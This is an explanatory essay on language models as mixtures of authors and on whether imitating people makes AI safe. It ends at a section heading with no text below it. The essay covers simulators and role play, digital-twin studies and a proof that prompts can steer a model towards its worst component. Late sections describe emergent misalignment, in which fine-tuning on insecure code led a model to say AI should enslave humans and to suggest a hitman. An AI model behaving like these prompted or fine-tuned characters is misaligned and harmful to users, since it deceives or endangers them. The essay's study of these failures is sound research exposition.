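P(a | text) comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The rule multiplies the share of authors of type a by the chance that such an author would have written the text so far, then rescales the results to add up to 1 across all types. Nobody programs a language model to do this, but the log loss rewards predictions that match the result.

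Suppose a corpus consists of short computer programs. Careful authors wrote 90% of them, and 1% of their lines are flawed. Careless authors wrote the other 10%, and 50% of their lines are flawed. The first line of a new program therefore has a 5.9% chance of being flawed (0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.5).

Before the first line, the odds that the author is careless are 1 to 9. A careless author is 50 times as likely as a careful one to write a flawed line, so a flawed first line raises the odds to 50 to 9, a probability of 84.7%. The chance that the next line is flawed is then 0.847 · 0.5 + 0.153 · 0.01, or about 42.5%.

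| Lines so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance that the next line is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.9% |
| One flawed | 84.7% | 42.5% |
| Two flawed | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| One sound | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Five sound | 0.4% | 1.2% |

For a single operator with a steady 5.9% chance of a flaw in each line, the last column would be 5.9% in every row. The mixture has the same average rate, so counting flaws wouldn't distinguish the two, but its flaws are concentrated in fewer programs. The operator makes no mistakes in 54% of ten-line programs, compared with 81% for the mixture. The mixture also gets at least half the lines wrong in 6.2% of programs, while the operator does so in about one in 7,000. The mixture is therefore the better programmer if a single flaw ruins a program, though it may be the worse one if reviewers can fix a few flaws but not many.

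A flawed line changes the prediction in the same way whether a user pasted it in or the model wrote it because it couldn't do any better. The wrong totals that Sinha and colleagues planted in chat histories may have worked this way too.

A trusted operator's reliability also varies. When she is tired, she makes several mistakes in a row, so a faithful copy of her would be more likely to make another mistake after the first, because the first is evidence of tiredness. But her colleagues probably know how badly she performs on her worst days. A model that imitates all web authors can behave as badly as the worst authors in its training corpus, and nobody knows all of those authors.

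Good behaviour in one context is therefore weaker evidence about other contexts for a model than for a single person. An operator who has written a thousand honest business letters will probably be honest in the next one, even when replying to a swindler. A model with the same record may have been honest because each letter began like an honest person's, so it might not be honest when replying to a swindler.

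### Models as producers of characters

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten has remarked that early theorists such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had to speculate about AI motives before there were any AIs worth aligning. They considered agents, which pursue a built-in goal; genies, which follow orders; and oracles, which answer questions. He doesn't list human imitators, although Christiano and others were proposing them at the time.

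In *Simulators*, janus argued that GPT models are none of these. A base model given an order or a question may add more orders or questions instead of obeying or answering. Alexander retells a story from the essay about a user who got a poor answer, told the model to simulate a very clever version of itself, and then got the right answer. In terms of the mixture, the new wording made it more likely that someone who knew the answer was writing.

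janus calls such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The comparison is with physics, whose laws govern a person and a rock alike without wanting anything for either. A model can write a character with a plan and then, in the next paragraph, write the oversight committee that foils it. janus also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals at all. Better prediction alone doesn't make the characters better people.

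janus discusses Christiano's mimicry by name and finds it a poor description of GPT. The term suggests a copy of one person. janus thinks that even a set of people from which the prompt selects one is too narrow, because most useful prompts describe situations that nobody in the corpus wrote about, and because each new token changes the context and with it the character. This is a good argument against imagining a model as a shelf of recorded individuals. But it doesn't count against the mixture formula, in which a can be any kind of author the model is able to infer, including one who never existed. A copy of a single operator would also have to handle situations she never met.

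Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why a model that predicts text would need to infer what the text's author is like. Suppose a text begins by giving the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, the model needs some idea of what else someone who believes this would believe, though hardly anyone in its training data believes it.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A. Another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had one author, and nothing in it identified the author's type. He trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 of these articles. When it generated new ones, 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author, and only someone who believed both sets could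 have written the other 36%.

A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. That is about as good as possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16, and those statements can't distinguish that author from one who believes only that set. Andreas could also choose which type of author the network imitated. When he started the network in its average state for A articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

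This result is clear, but it comes from a very simple setting. Andreas also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of the network's units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and its activity predicted whether a rating was positive with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value. A reviewer's opinion is easy to infer because reviewers write to express it. janus's tests of GPT-4 suggested that identifying a particular person is harder.

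Models can also fail to write consistently as one person. Andreas quotes GPT-3 text in which someone claims never to have eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood. No author with consistent beliefs would write both statements.

### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing a chatbot as playing a part. This lets people use words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them literally to the network. They were writing mainly about base models prompted to hold a conversation, and weren't sure how well the description would fit models after reinforcement learning.

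They add that the model is closer to an improviser who hasn't decided who the character is than to an actor who has studied a role in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and answers yes or no until the other guesses it. A chatbot that has kept no hidden notes gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having settled on an object. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

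A single transcript would look normal, because a person with a teapot in mind could have given the same answers. The difference appears only when someone reruns the conversation from the same point. The same is true of character. An honest operator was honest before the conversation began, but after a model has written honestly for ten pages, several possible authors may still remain, and they may differ about what to do on page eleven.

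Shanahan and colleagues say that a base model has no true voice beneath its characters, so a chatbot that makes threats isn't revealing a hidden agenda. They find this only somewhat reassuring, because a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account could still lose a user real money while playing a swindler.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this account to finished assistants, whose developers use post-training to select and refine one character. They find the account useful but are unsure how complete it is. In particular, they leave open whether a model might have goals that don't belong to any of its characters. They also warn against reading too much into mistakes. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the error or may not have known better. Similarly, a model that makes a mistake may be accurately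 imitating a careless author, or it may be trying to imitate a careful one and failing.

### Prompting a mixture towards its worst part

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what a mixture implies for someone who wants a model to behave badly. They write the model's distribution over text as

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is everything else and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt.

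Their main theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero, however small it is.
- When the bad component writes, each further sentence gives at least a certain amount of evidence, on average, that P₋ wrote it and not P₊.
- The bad component behaves badly on average, whatever text comes before.

Under these assumptions, there is always a prompt that makes the model's average behaviour about as bad as that of P₋. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

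The number of flawed lines a prompt needs to make a careless author likely grows slowly as careless authors become rarer. In the example of the careless programmers, each flawed line multiplies the odds of a careless author by 50. If only one author in a million were careless, four flawed lines would raise the probability of a careless author to 86%. If careless authors were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, six lines would raise it to 94%.

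Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common precautions. Adding a fixed opening text that shows good behaviour increases the prompt length needed, roughly in proportion to the opening text's own length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user needs more text to outweigh them. Generating n answers and keeping the best one increases the prompt length needed by an amount that grows with the logarithm of n. The results for opening texts and conversations need further assumptions about how similar the two components are.

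The theorem depends on the assumptions that the worse part of the distribution is bad in every context and that its text keeps distinguishing it from the better part. Anyone can split a distribution into a better and a worse part on paper, so the split alone proves nothing. A fraudster who writes mostly ordinary letters, for example, provides little evidence of fraud per sentence and might behave well in many contexts.

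Nobody knows how to extract the true components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave badly and used them as stand-ins for those components. A Llama 2 chat model drifted towards the bad behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They also estimated that bad behaviour was about five times less distinguishable in a base model than in one trained with human feedback. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish.

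The proof doesn't require many authors, so it would also apply to a copy of one operator if some part of her conduct met the assumptions. Trusting an operator includes believing that no part of her conduct is bad in every context. It would be hard to believe the same of all web authors, given how much abuse and fraud there is on the web.

### Whose voice comes out

Kang and colleagues tested whether models write like the people in a conversation, a question close to that of whose opinions a model expresses. They used seven open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each model wrote a person's next turn in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and dialogues in which two people complete a task. The researchers generated eight continuations for each of about 4,200 points in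 these conversations.

One test compared how well a model predicted the person's actual words with how well it predicted its own. The two scores should match if both texts come from the same distribution. They nearly matched for the base models, but the instruction-tuned models predicted their own text very well and the human text much less well.

A model can match on this test and still imitate people badly. If it gave every token the same probability, its figures would match perfectly because every token would be equally improbable, but it would produce gibberish. Kang and colleagues therefore also compared whole collections of human and generated turns, using a score that falls if a model leaves out things people say or adds things they don't. Overall, they found the base models more accurate than the instruction-tuned ones, and closer to people in the variety of their words and meanings.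 But the base models sometimes went off topic, and in long conversations they could drift from what the person wanted.

These tests measure how people talk, and a model could get that right while getting the mix of political or moral views wrong. The argument that a base model should match people in general also depends on the training text being representative, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Pretraining weights people by how much text they wrote, so somebody who wrote a thousand posts has a thousand times the influence of somebody who wrote one of the same length, and a person who never wrote anything online has none. Since people in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the text, a base model's default voice is probably closer to theirs. An assistant's stated opinions are even harder to trace to the web, because post-training is meant to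 produce one consistent voice.

Describing a person in the context doesn't narrow the model's imitation to one individual. If the context mentions only a 40-year-old nurse who lives in Ohio, one run of the model may give her two children and another none. Kang and colleagues don't regard this as an error, because many people fit the description and each run samples from them again. An experimenter who wants the same nurse throughout has to add each new detail to the context. Long life stories and samples of someone's own dialogue narrow the possibilities much further.

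### Advantages of a crowd

A mixture can also be better than any one operator. In the example of the programmers, five sound lines lower the rate of flaws to 1.2%, while a copy of the operator stays at 5.9% whatever the opening. The mixture also includes people who are better than whoever the developers would have hired, and it doesn't depend on the choice of a single person. If developers trust the wrong operator, every copy of her has the same vice.

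Variety lets developers choose among different replies. Kang and colleagues tested what they call a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one. The second model cannot edit the replies, so the result keeps the base model's variety. The tandem model achieved the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. However, they were selecting for realism, and selecting for safety may be harder because the selecting model has to recognise bad replies, and someone trying to misuse the system can make nearly all the candidates bad.

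A model is also easier to investigate than a person. Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating an answer many times. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers should vary widely, whereas a character that sincerely holds an outdated belief should keep repeating it. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but it has to tell different lies to people who know different things. Suppose a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer, and one buyer knows only the car's mileage while another knows only its age. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so an investigator who plays both buyers can catch it.

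A copy of one operator would allow the same tests, so this advantage comes from being software and not from having many authors. Training on many authors does provide more examples of human behavior, including deception. Marks and colleagues argue that a model represents an assistant's deception in much the same way as the deception of people in its training text. If so, researchers can study the many examples of deception in that text to learn what to look for inside the model. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite work that found internal features for traits such as sarcasm and secrecy. The features were active on text in which people showed the trait, and artificially activating them made an assistant show it too. Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from human text may be the easiest to find, in which case this evidence makes models look more readable than they are.

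### Christiano's mixed crowd

Christiano once considered how to get useful work out of a crowd that nobody could vouch for. In Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, he imagines having ten programs, each as capable as a person. He suspects that one or two of them will be helpful and that the others may be malicious. His rough proposal works like this:

1. Each agent gets a budget of points, which it can spend on extra computing power.
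2. Any agent can propose an action, claiming that the user would approve of it, and name a price for the time it spent thinking.
3. Any other agent can challenge the action or the price. The two then argue, and the user decides who is right.
4. If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the proposer earns points. If one does, the action doesn't happen and the challenger earns points at the proposer's expense.

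The agents could be very clever and their arguments frequent and complicated, while the user has almost no time. Christiano suggested that the agents bet points on what the user would believe after hearing the arguments, so that the user could consider only the claims on which the agents strongly disagreed. He guessed that this scheme would work if and only if the arguments themselves worked.

Finding the helpful agent and discarding the rest would be simpler, but Christiano thought this might be very difficult. Perhaps none of the ten would reliably want to help in every context, and the characters that a base model produces normally don't.

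The scheme assumes that the agents are separate, that each has its own budget to protect, and that a helpful agent stays helpful in the next round. The characters in a language model's output are not separate in this way. If one model writes both sides of an argument in a single text, the malicious side's words become part of the context for the helpful side's reply. Developers could keep the texts apart by running ten copies of the model with ten different prompts, but all ten would still use the same network. If that network has learned something false, the error may go uncorrected in all ten.

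## How well can a language model imitate one particular person?

A model trained on the writing of millions of people can still be used to imitate one of them. Experiments that test how well this works are the closest existing test of what the early proposals called for, such as the 2016 target of doing what a trusted human would have done.

Researchers use prompting or fine-tuning to simulate a specific person, and often call the simulation a digital twin. In prompting, they put material about the person into the model's context, such as an interview or a completed questionnaire, and tell the model to answer as that person would. This doesn't change the model's parameters. In terms of the author mixture, the material makes it more probable that someone like that person is the author of the next words. In fine-tuning, researchers change the parameters by training the model further on records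 of what people did. The fine-tuning studies described here pool many people's records, so the model can tell individuals apart only by the information about each one in its context.

### A thousand interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 people chosen to represent the US population. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views on current issues. The researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the interviewee. Each person and their simulation then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and behaviour. Two weeks later, each person answered the same questions again.

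When participants answered the questions a second time, they repeated 81% of their original answers. The simulations matched 69% of those original answers, while random guessing would have matched 27%. Dividing each simulation's score by its person's consistency gives an average of 0.85, where 1 means the simulation matched the original answers as often as the person did. Simulations that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interviews closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and 1.

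Some of this is closer to looking up answers than to imitating someone. In a later version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answer in their interviews for about one in ten of the scored questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, the model can infer that someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The person's way of speaking hardly mattered, since the simulations matched 69.4% of answers with full transcripts and 68.7% with bullet-point summaries that kept only the facts.

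The simulations did worse at predicting what people would do with money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else, and could earn real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices differed by 0.21 on average from the ones they made two weeks later. In the later version, the simulations' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29, however much they knew about the person, which is about the same as the 0.28 error from predicting the group's average choice for everyone. The simulations' choices were too close to whatever would earn a player the most, and interviews didn't correct this. This is more worrying than wrong survey answers if the goal is to copy a trusted operator, because the reason for copying her is how she acts when something is at stake.

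### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each person's digital twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers.

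The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that did too.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
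|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197²). The hundreds of extra answers did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount over the 14 demographic facts alone. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the dataset, but the highest correlation they got was 0.232.

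Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Suppose the typical answers to three questions are 2, 4 and 6. Anna answers 1, 4 and 6, and Ben answers 3, 4 and 7. If a model predicts the typical answers for both, its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with Anna's answers and 0.96 with Ben's, even though it has learned nothing that distinguishes the two.

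The twins also stayed close to the model's default. On average, a twin's answer was 25% of the scale away from its person's answer, but only 17.5% away from the answer the same model gave without information about any person. The twins varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people were, and more in favour of regulating fees. They also tended to answer every factual question correctly, whether or not the person did. If developers copied a trusted operator this way, much of the copy's behaviour would come from the underlying model, and their trust in the operator would be no reason to trust that behaviour.

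Better models and richer material may fix some of this. In the later version of Park and colleagues' paper, a simulation given only demographic facts agreed with its person on 61% of survey questions and with a generic simulation on 75%. A simulation given both an interview and survey answers agreed with its person on 73% and with the generic simulation on 64%. The people themselves repeated 80% of their answers. But much of that material was answers to other survey questions, whereas Peng and colleagues mostly tested the twins on subjects far from those in their prompts. It isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation the person had never discussed.

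### Averages and individuals

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want a swimming pool. A model given only this figure can simulate each resident by answering "yes" with probability 0.6. The simulated town will be very close to 60% in favour, but the model will match only about 52% of the residents (0.6² + 0.4²). It could match 60% by always answering "yes", but then the simulated town would be unanimous. A model can therefore reproduce a group's split of opinion without any information about its individual members, and matching more individuals can make the simulated group less realistic.

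Errors about individuals can also cancel out in an average. If a model overestimates one person's generosity and underestimates another's by the same amount, its average for the two is still correct. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which criticizes such simulations, cites a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and human ratings. The model could therefore predict which acts people generally consider worse, but the correlation doesn't show that it could predict which of two people would be more forgiving of a given act.

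*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that predicts how groups will answer survey questions, without interviewing anyone. On questions it was not trained on, about 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have to move to a different option to match the real ones. Using the national result for every group would misplace about 5.6%, so a prediction that ignores differences between groups is already fairly good.

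Averages aren't always accurate, however. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the people's, which is roughly the error to expect from estimating the average by asking ten people at random. When Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with their participants, the simulations showed the same four significant effects as the people did, but the simulated effects were far too large. In the later version, even simulations with interviews and survey answers overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

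*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that people's answers depend on context and chance, and this noise limits how closely any twin can match them. If people's answers on two days have a correlation of 0.64, even a perfect model of their stable views can reach a correlation of only 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with their answers. But noise is unlikely to be the main reason for Peng and colleagues' result, because it would limit a perfect model to 0.2 only if the correlation between the two days were 0.04.

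### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on people's choices in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. Each text describes one participant's session, starting with the instructions and then giving every choice and its result in order. The researchers applied the log loss only to the tokens that recorded the participant's choices. This is behavioural cloning, but the text records the person's situation much more fully than a web page does, because it includes most of what the participant saw.

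The new model, Centaur, had an average loss per choice of 0.44 on participants who weren't in its training data, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted people's choices better than Llama in kinds of experiments it hadn't trained on, including one on logical reasoning.

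Centaur still mostly imitates people in general. It can learn about a particular participant only from that person's behavior earlier in the session. Binz and colleagues say they want to add information such as age and personality so that a future model can capture individual differences. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built digital twins on Centaur than with GPT-4.1, though they suggest this may be because Centaur's base model is weaker or because they used it on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

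A model can predict someone's next choice well and still behave unlike them when it makes the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, but after 50 rounds the rates swap. People usually repeat their last choice, so a model that always predicts a repeat is usually right. But if that model plays the game itself, it keeps choosing the same machine long after a person would have switched.

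In their tests, Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama but adapted less well to the swap when it played on its own, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had to predict came from a standard formula for human learning, not from real people, so this is indirect evidence. Namazova and colleagues used human data for two other tasks. In one, people explore more with six choices left than with one, but Centaur's own play didn't show this difference. In the other, a card-sorting task it hadn't trained on, Centaur made considerably more mistakes than people.

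Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploration game alone, and found that it scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored about as much. They compared total scores and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur picked the better machine at each stage. A model could match people's overall results without changing its behaviour at the same points as they do. The stage-by-stage comparison is more informative for anyone who wants to use a copy in place of a person, because the copy would have to choose without a human's earlier choices to guide it.

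Other critics found Centaur too capable in some respects. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports complaints that it remembers far more digits than people can and reacts at superhuman speed. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike a person's. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether it understands its instructions or just exploits statistical patterns in the experiments.

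*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of human thought. This objection is serious for a psychological theory but less so for an imitator, which only has to behave as the person would. Still, if developers knew that an imitator chose its actions for the same reasons as the person, they would have some grounds for trusting it in situations they hadn't tested.

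### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests consist of separate questions or short games. A copy that does an operator's job would have to work on a project for days, remember why it made earlier decisions and deal with its own mistakes. A simulation might answer 177 survey questions well and still do this badly.

The tests also contain few, if any, choices with serious consequences. Suppose a copy would do something disastrous in one decision out of a thousand. A test of 177 decisions would have an 84% chance of missing the problem (0.999¹⁷⁷ ≈ 0.84), even if it included such situations at their normal rate. If the problem did occur, developers would struggle to recognise it, because today's simulations so often disagree with the people they imitate on ordinary questions. Developers also can't easily collect demonstrations of how an operator would respond to a huge bribe, because she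 may never have been offered one.

None of these studies measures whether a simulation learns as its person does over months. Park and colleagues brought people back after two weeks to measure how consistent their responses were, not what they had learned in the meantime. An operator who spends a year on a new subject will demonstrate tasks differently afterward. Her simulation may have only the knowledge she had when the recording stopped, plus whatever it can infer from the text in its context.

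### Wyeth's revival of the early idea

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, returned to the idea of copying a trusted person in two online proposals in 2025. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he compares alignment to uploading, or running a person's mind as software. Developers would use imitation learning, rather than a brain scan, to build a system that behaves as the person does.

His augmentation and distillation proposal tries to make such a copy more capable in stages, much like the imitative amplification that Hubinger described. The person works with AI advisers, using a procedure meant to withstand bad advice. Developers then distill the result by training a model to imitate it. The proposal relies on Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitation learning is probably existentially safe.

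In the comments, a critic objected that imitation learning captures a snapshot of a person. A human can go from knowing nothing about a field to being an expert in several months. A base model can use new information in its context, but its parameters stay fixed while it runs, and the critic thought the context was a poor substitute for real learning. If so, every distillation step would lose the ability to learn, which is what makes a human researcher useful.

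The critic's example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Developers can easily train another network to copy AlphaZero's moves at grandmaster level, a rating of about 2,500. But the critic was sure that if they trained a network on the entire record of AlphaZero's improvement up to that level and then froze it, the network couldn't keep improving to 3,500 just by extending the pattern. Wyeth agreed about current methods, but he thought a future imitator could reach 3,500 if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero did.

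Developers could add a separate learning process so that the copy kept improving, but the critic argued that this would remove the reason for thinking the copy was safe. For example, if an AI learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, and then keeps learning with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind because chasing the ghosts earns points.

Wyeth replied that he wanted better imitation learning, not an additional objective. It would copy a person faithfully over longer periods, including how the person learns. The copy might change its own parameters as it worked, but it would have learned how to do so by imitation. He admitted that current methods aren't faithful enough for his plan. But he expected the researchers who solve continued learning for language models to solve it for imitators too, since the obstacles are similar.

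This reply preserves the safety argument in principle, because imitation remains the only objective. But it requires far more of the copy, which must also learn from experience as the operator would. Two people with the same opinions today might draw different lessons from the same year of work, so a copy could match an operator on every initial test and later differ from her. To check for this, developers would need to give both similar experiences and compare them over a long period.

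The critic also doubted that imitators would keep up with other AI systems. If nobody had ever played Go, there would be no games to imitate, but a program could still learn by playing against itself. Other systems might therefore learn to handle new subjects long before imitators do. Wyeth expected his approach to reduce capability somewhat, but saw no reason for imitators to lag far behind.

The critic asked why developers would bother with repeated rounds of augmentation if they could copy how a person learns, since they could then run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth thought that running many copies for short periods could be powerful, but probably less so than other available options. If one copy ran for the equivalent of 1,000 years, it isn't clear what a faithful copy should do, because no human has lived that long.

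## Is an imitator safe when the people it imitates do harm?

An imitator that won't do anything its human wouldn't do is only as safe as that human, so a faithful copy of a forger will forge. The early proposals dealt with this by choosing a trusted operator to imitate, but the people who trust her have only seen how she behaves in situations she has already faced. A pretrained model has no such operator, and some of the people it learned from were cruel, dishonest or wrong.

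### Good people in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in two posts (both listed under December 2018 on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page) that researchers shouldn't assume that people are safe. He suspected that human values have the same weakness as image classifiers, which can be accurate on photographs like the ones they were trained on and give absurd answers to others. People formed their moral instincts in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range those instincts may be little better than random.

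He gives the example of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has evolved creatures that seem sentient. Can she shut it down? Does it help if she saves it first, but never plans to resume it? What if two identical copies are running? Few people have reliable instincts about these questions. Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

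Wei Dai also worried that well-meaning AI systems would push people into such situations. They might give people power faster than people could develop morally, or answer a sincere moral question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Some people would also use AI to manipulate others deliberately. He thought attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily check whether they have changed someone's mind, while it is hard to tell manipulation from useful information.

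An imitation of a person is in an unfamiliar situation from the start. Commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* pointed out that it can't get a hug and may have to make plans in which it copies itself or thinks faster on better hardware. An accurate imitation might also work out what it is and panic, as some people would. Another commenter thought people are fairly harmless mainly when they have little power over others, and expected a group of powerful imitations to become a clique hostile to real humans.

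Fast copies of a person will often meet situations that she would rarely meet herself. The fast copies of the careful clerk got through about 50 years of her work in an hour. If a situation where she would do something terrible comes up once in a 40-year career, the copies will meet it more than once an hour on average. They will also tend to react the same way, whereas someone in an office of different people might object. A manipulator who gets hold of a copy can also restart it after every failed attempt, until some bribe or argument works.

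Critics replied that the comparison with image classifiers is too pessimistic, because classifiers can fail on images almost identical to ones they handle correctly, while people can often notice when they don't understand a situation and think carefully. Wei Dai agreed that careful thought might eventually reach the right answer, but said it often goes wrong in the short term. He suggested Nazism and cults as possible examples of people overcoming one another's safeguards.

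A cautious imitator like the one Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed would hand an unfamiliar decision back to its human. This protects against the imitator copying the human inaccurately, but not against the human making a bad decision. Wei Dai suggested giving ultimate control to idealised people, such as simulated humans living together in a safe and familiar environment. Such a simulation isn't feasible yet, so an AI would learn from real people in the meantime and treat what it learned as provisional.

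### Ordinary faults in web text

Early tests of pretrained models found more mundane problems. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested how models continue sentence openings taken from the web. The models sometimes produced insults and slurs even when the opening was harmless. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on questions that many people get wrong because they believe a popular myth. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

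We would expect the second result from an imitator. If most people who write about a subject repeat a myth, a model that predicts text better will repeat it more reliably.

Both results are dated, because the models tested are several generations old. Developers have since put much more work into post-training, which steers a model away from such text. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They found that none of its answers were harmful, but that a small amount of further training could make the model give harmful answers.

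### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant replies with code that has a security hole. The requests never mention security, and the replies contain only code, with no comment or warning.

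The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to the eight questions, which have nothing to do with programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers sampled the answers at temperature 1 and used GPT-4o to score how harmful they were.

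They compared this model with three others:

- One trained in nearly the same way, but on secure code.
- One trained to stop refusing harmful requests.
- One trained on the same insecure code, but with users who had explicitly asked for it, for example for a lesson on security.

None showed similar behaviour. The last comparison is the most informative because the assistant's code is the same and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intention matters more than the content of its replies.

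We would expect that from a model that guesses who is writing. Suppose (with invented figures) that 5% of honest programmers' replies contain a security hole, compared with 90% of saboteurs' replies. Each insecure reply then multiplies the odds that the writer is a saboteur rather than an honest programmer by 18. But if the user asked for a security hole, an honest teacher and a saboteur would both supply one, so the reply is almost no evidence of which of them wrote it. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it favours any change that makes the replies in the training data more likely, and shifting towards a malicious author is one such change.

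Fine-tuning on data other than code can also make a model give harmful answers. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and misaligned and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The resulting model gave harmful answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples.

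The effect doesn't depend on post-training either. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It answered every question with more code, so they placed the questions inside a web application for it to complete. The model then gave harmful answers often, and more often than the post-trained version of the same model. A base model trained on secure code did not give them often. The exact rates are uncertain because an answer containing malicious code can count as both the behavior the model was taught and new behavior.

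### A character the model already had

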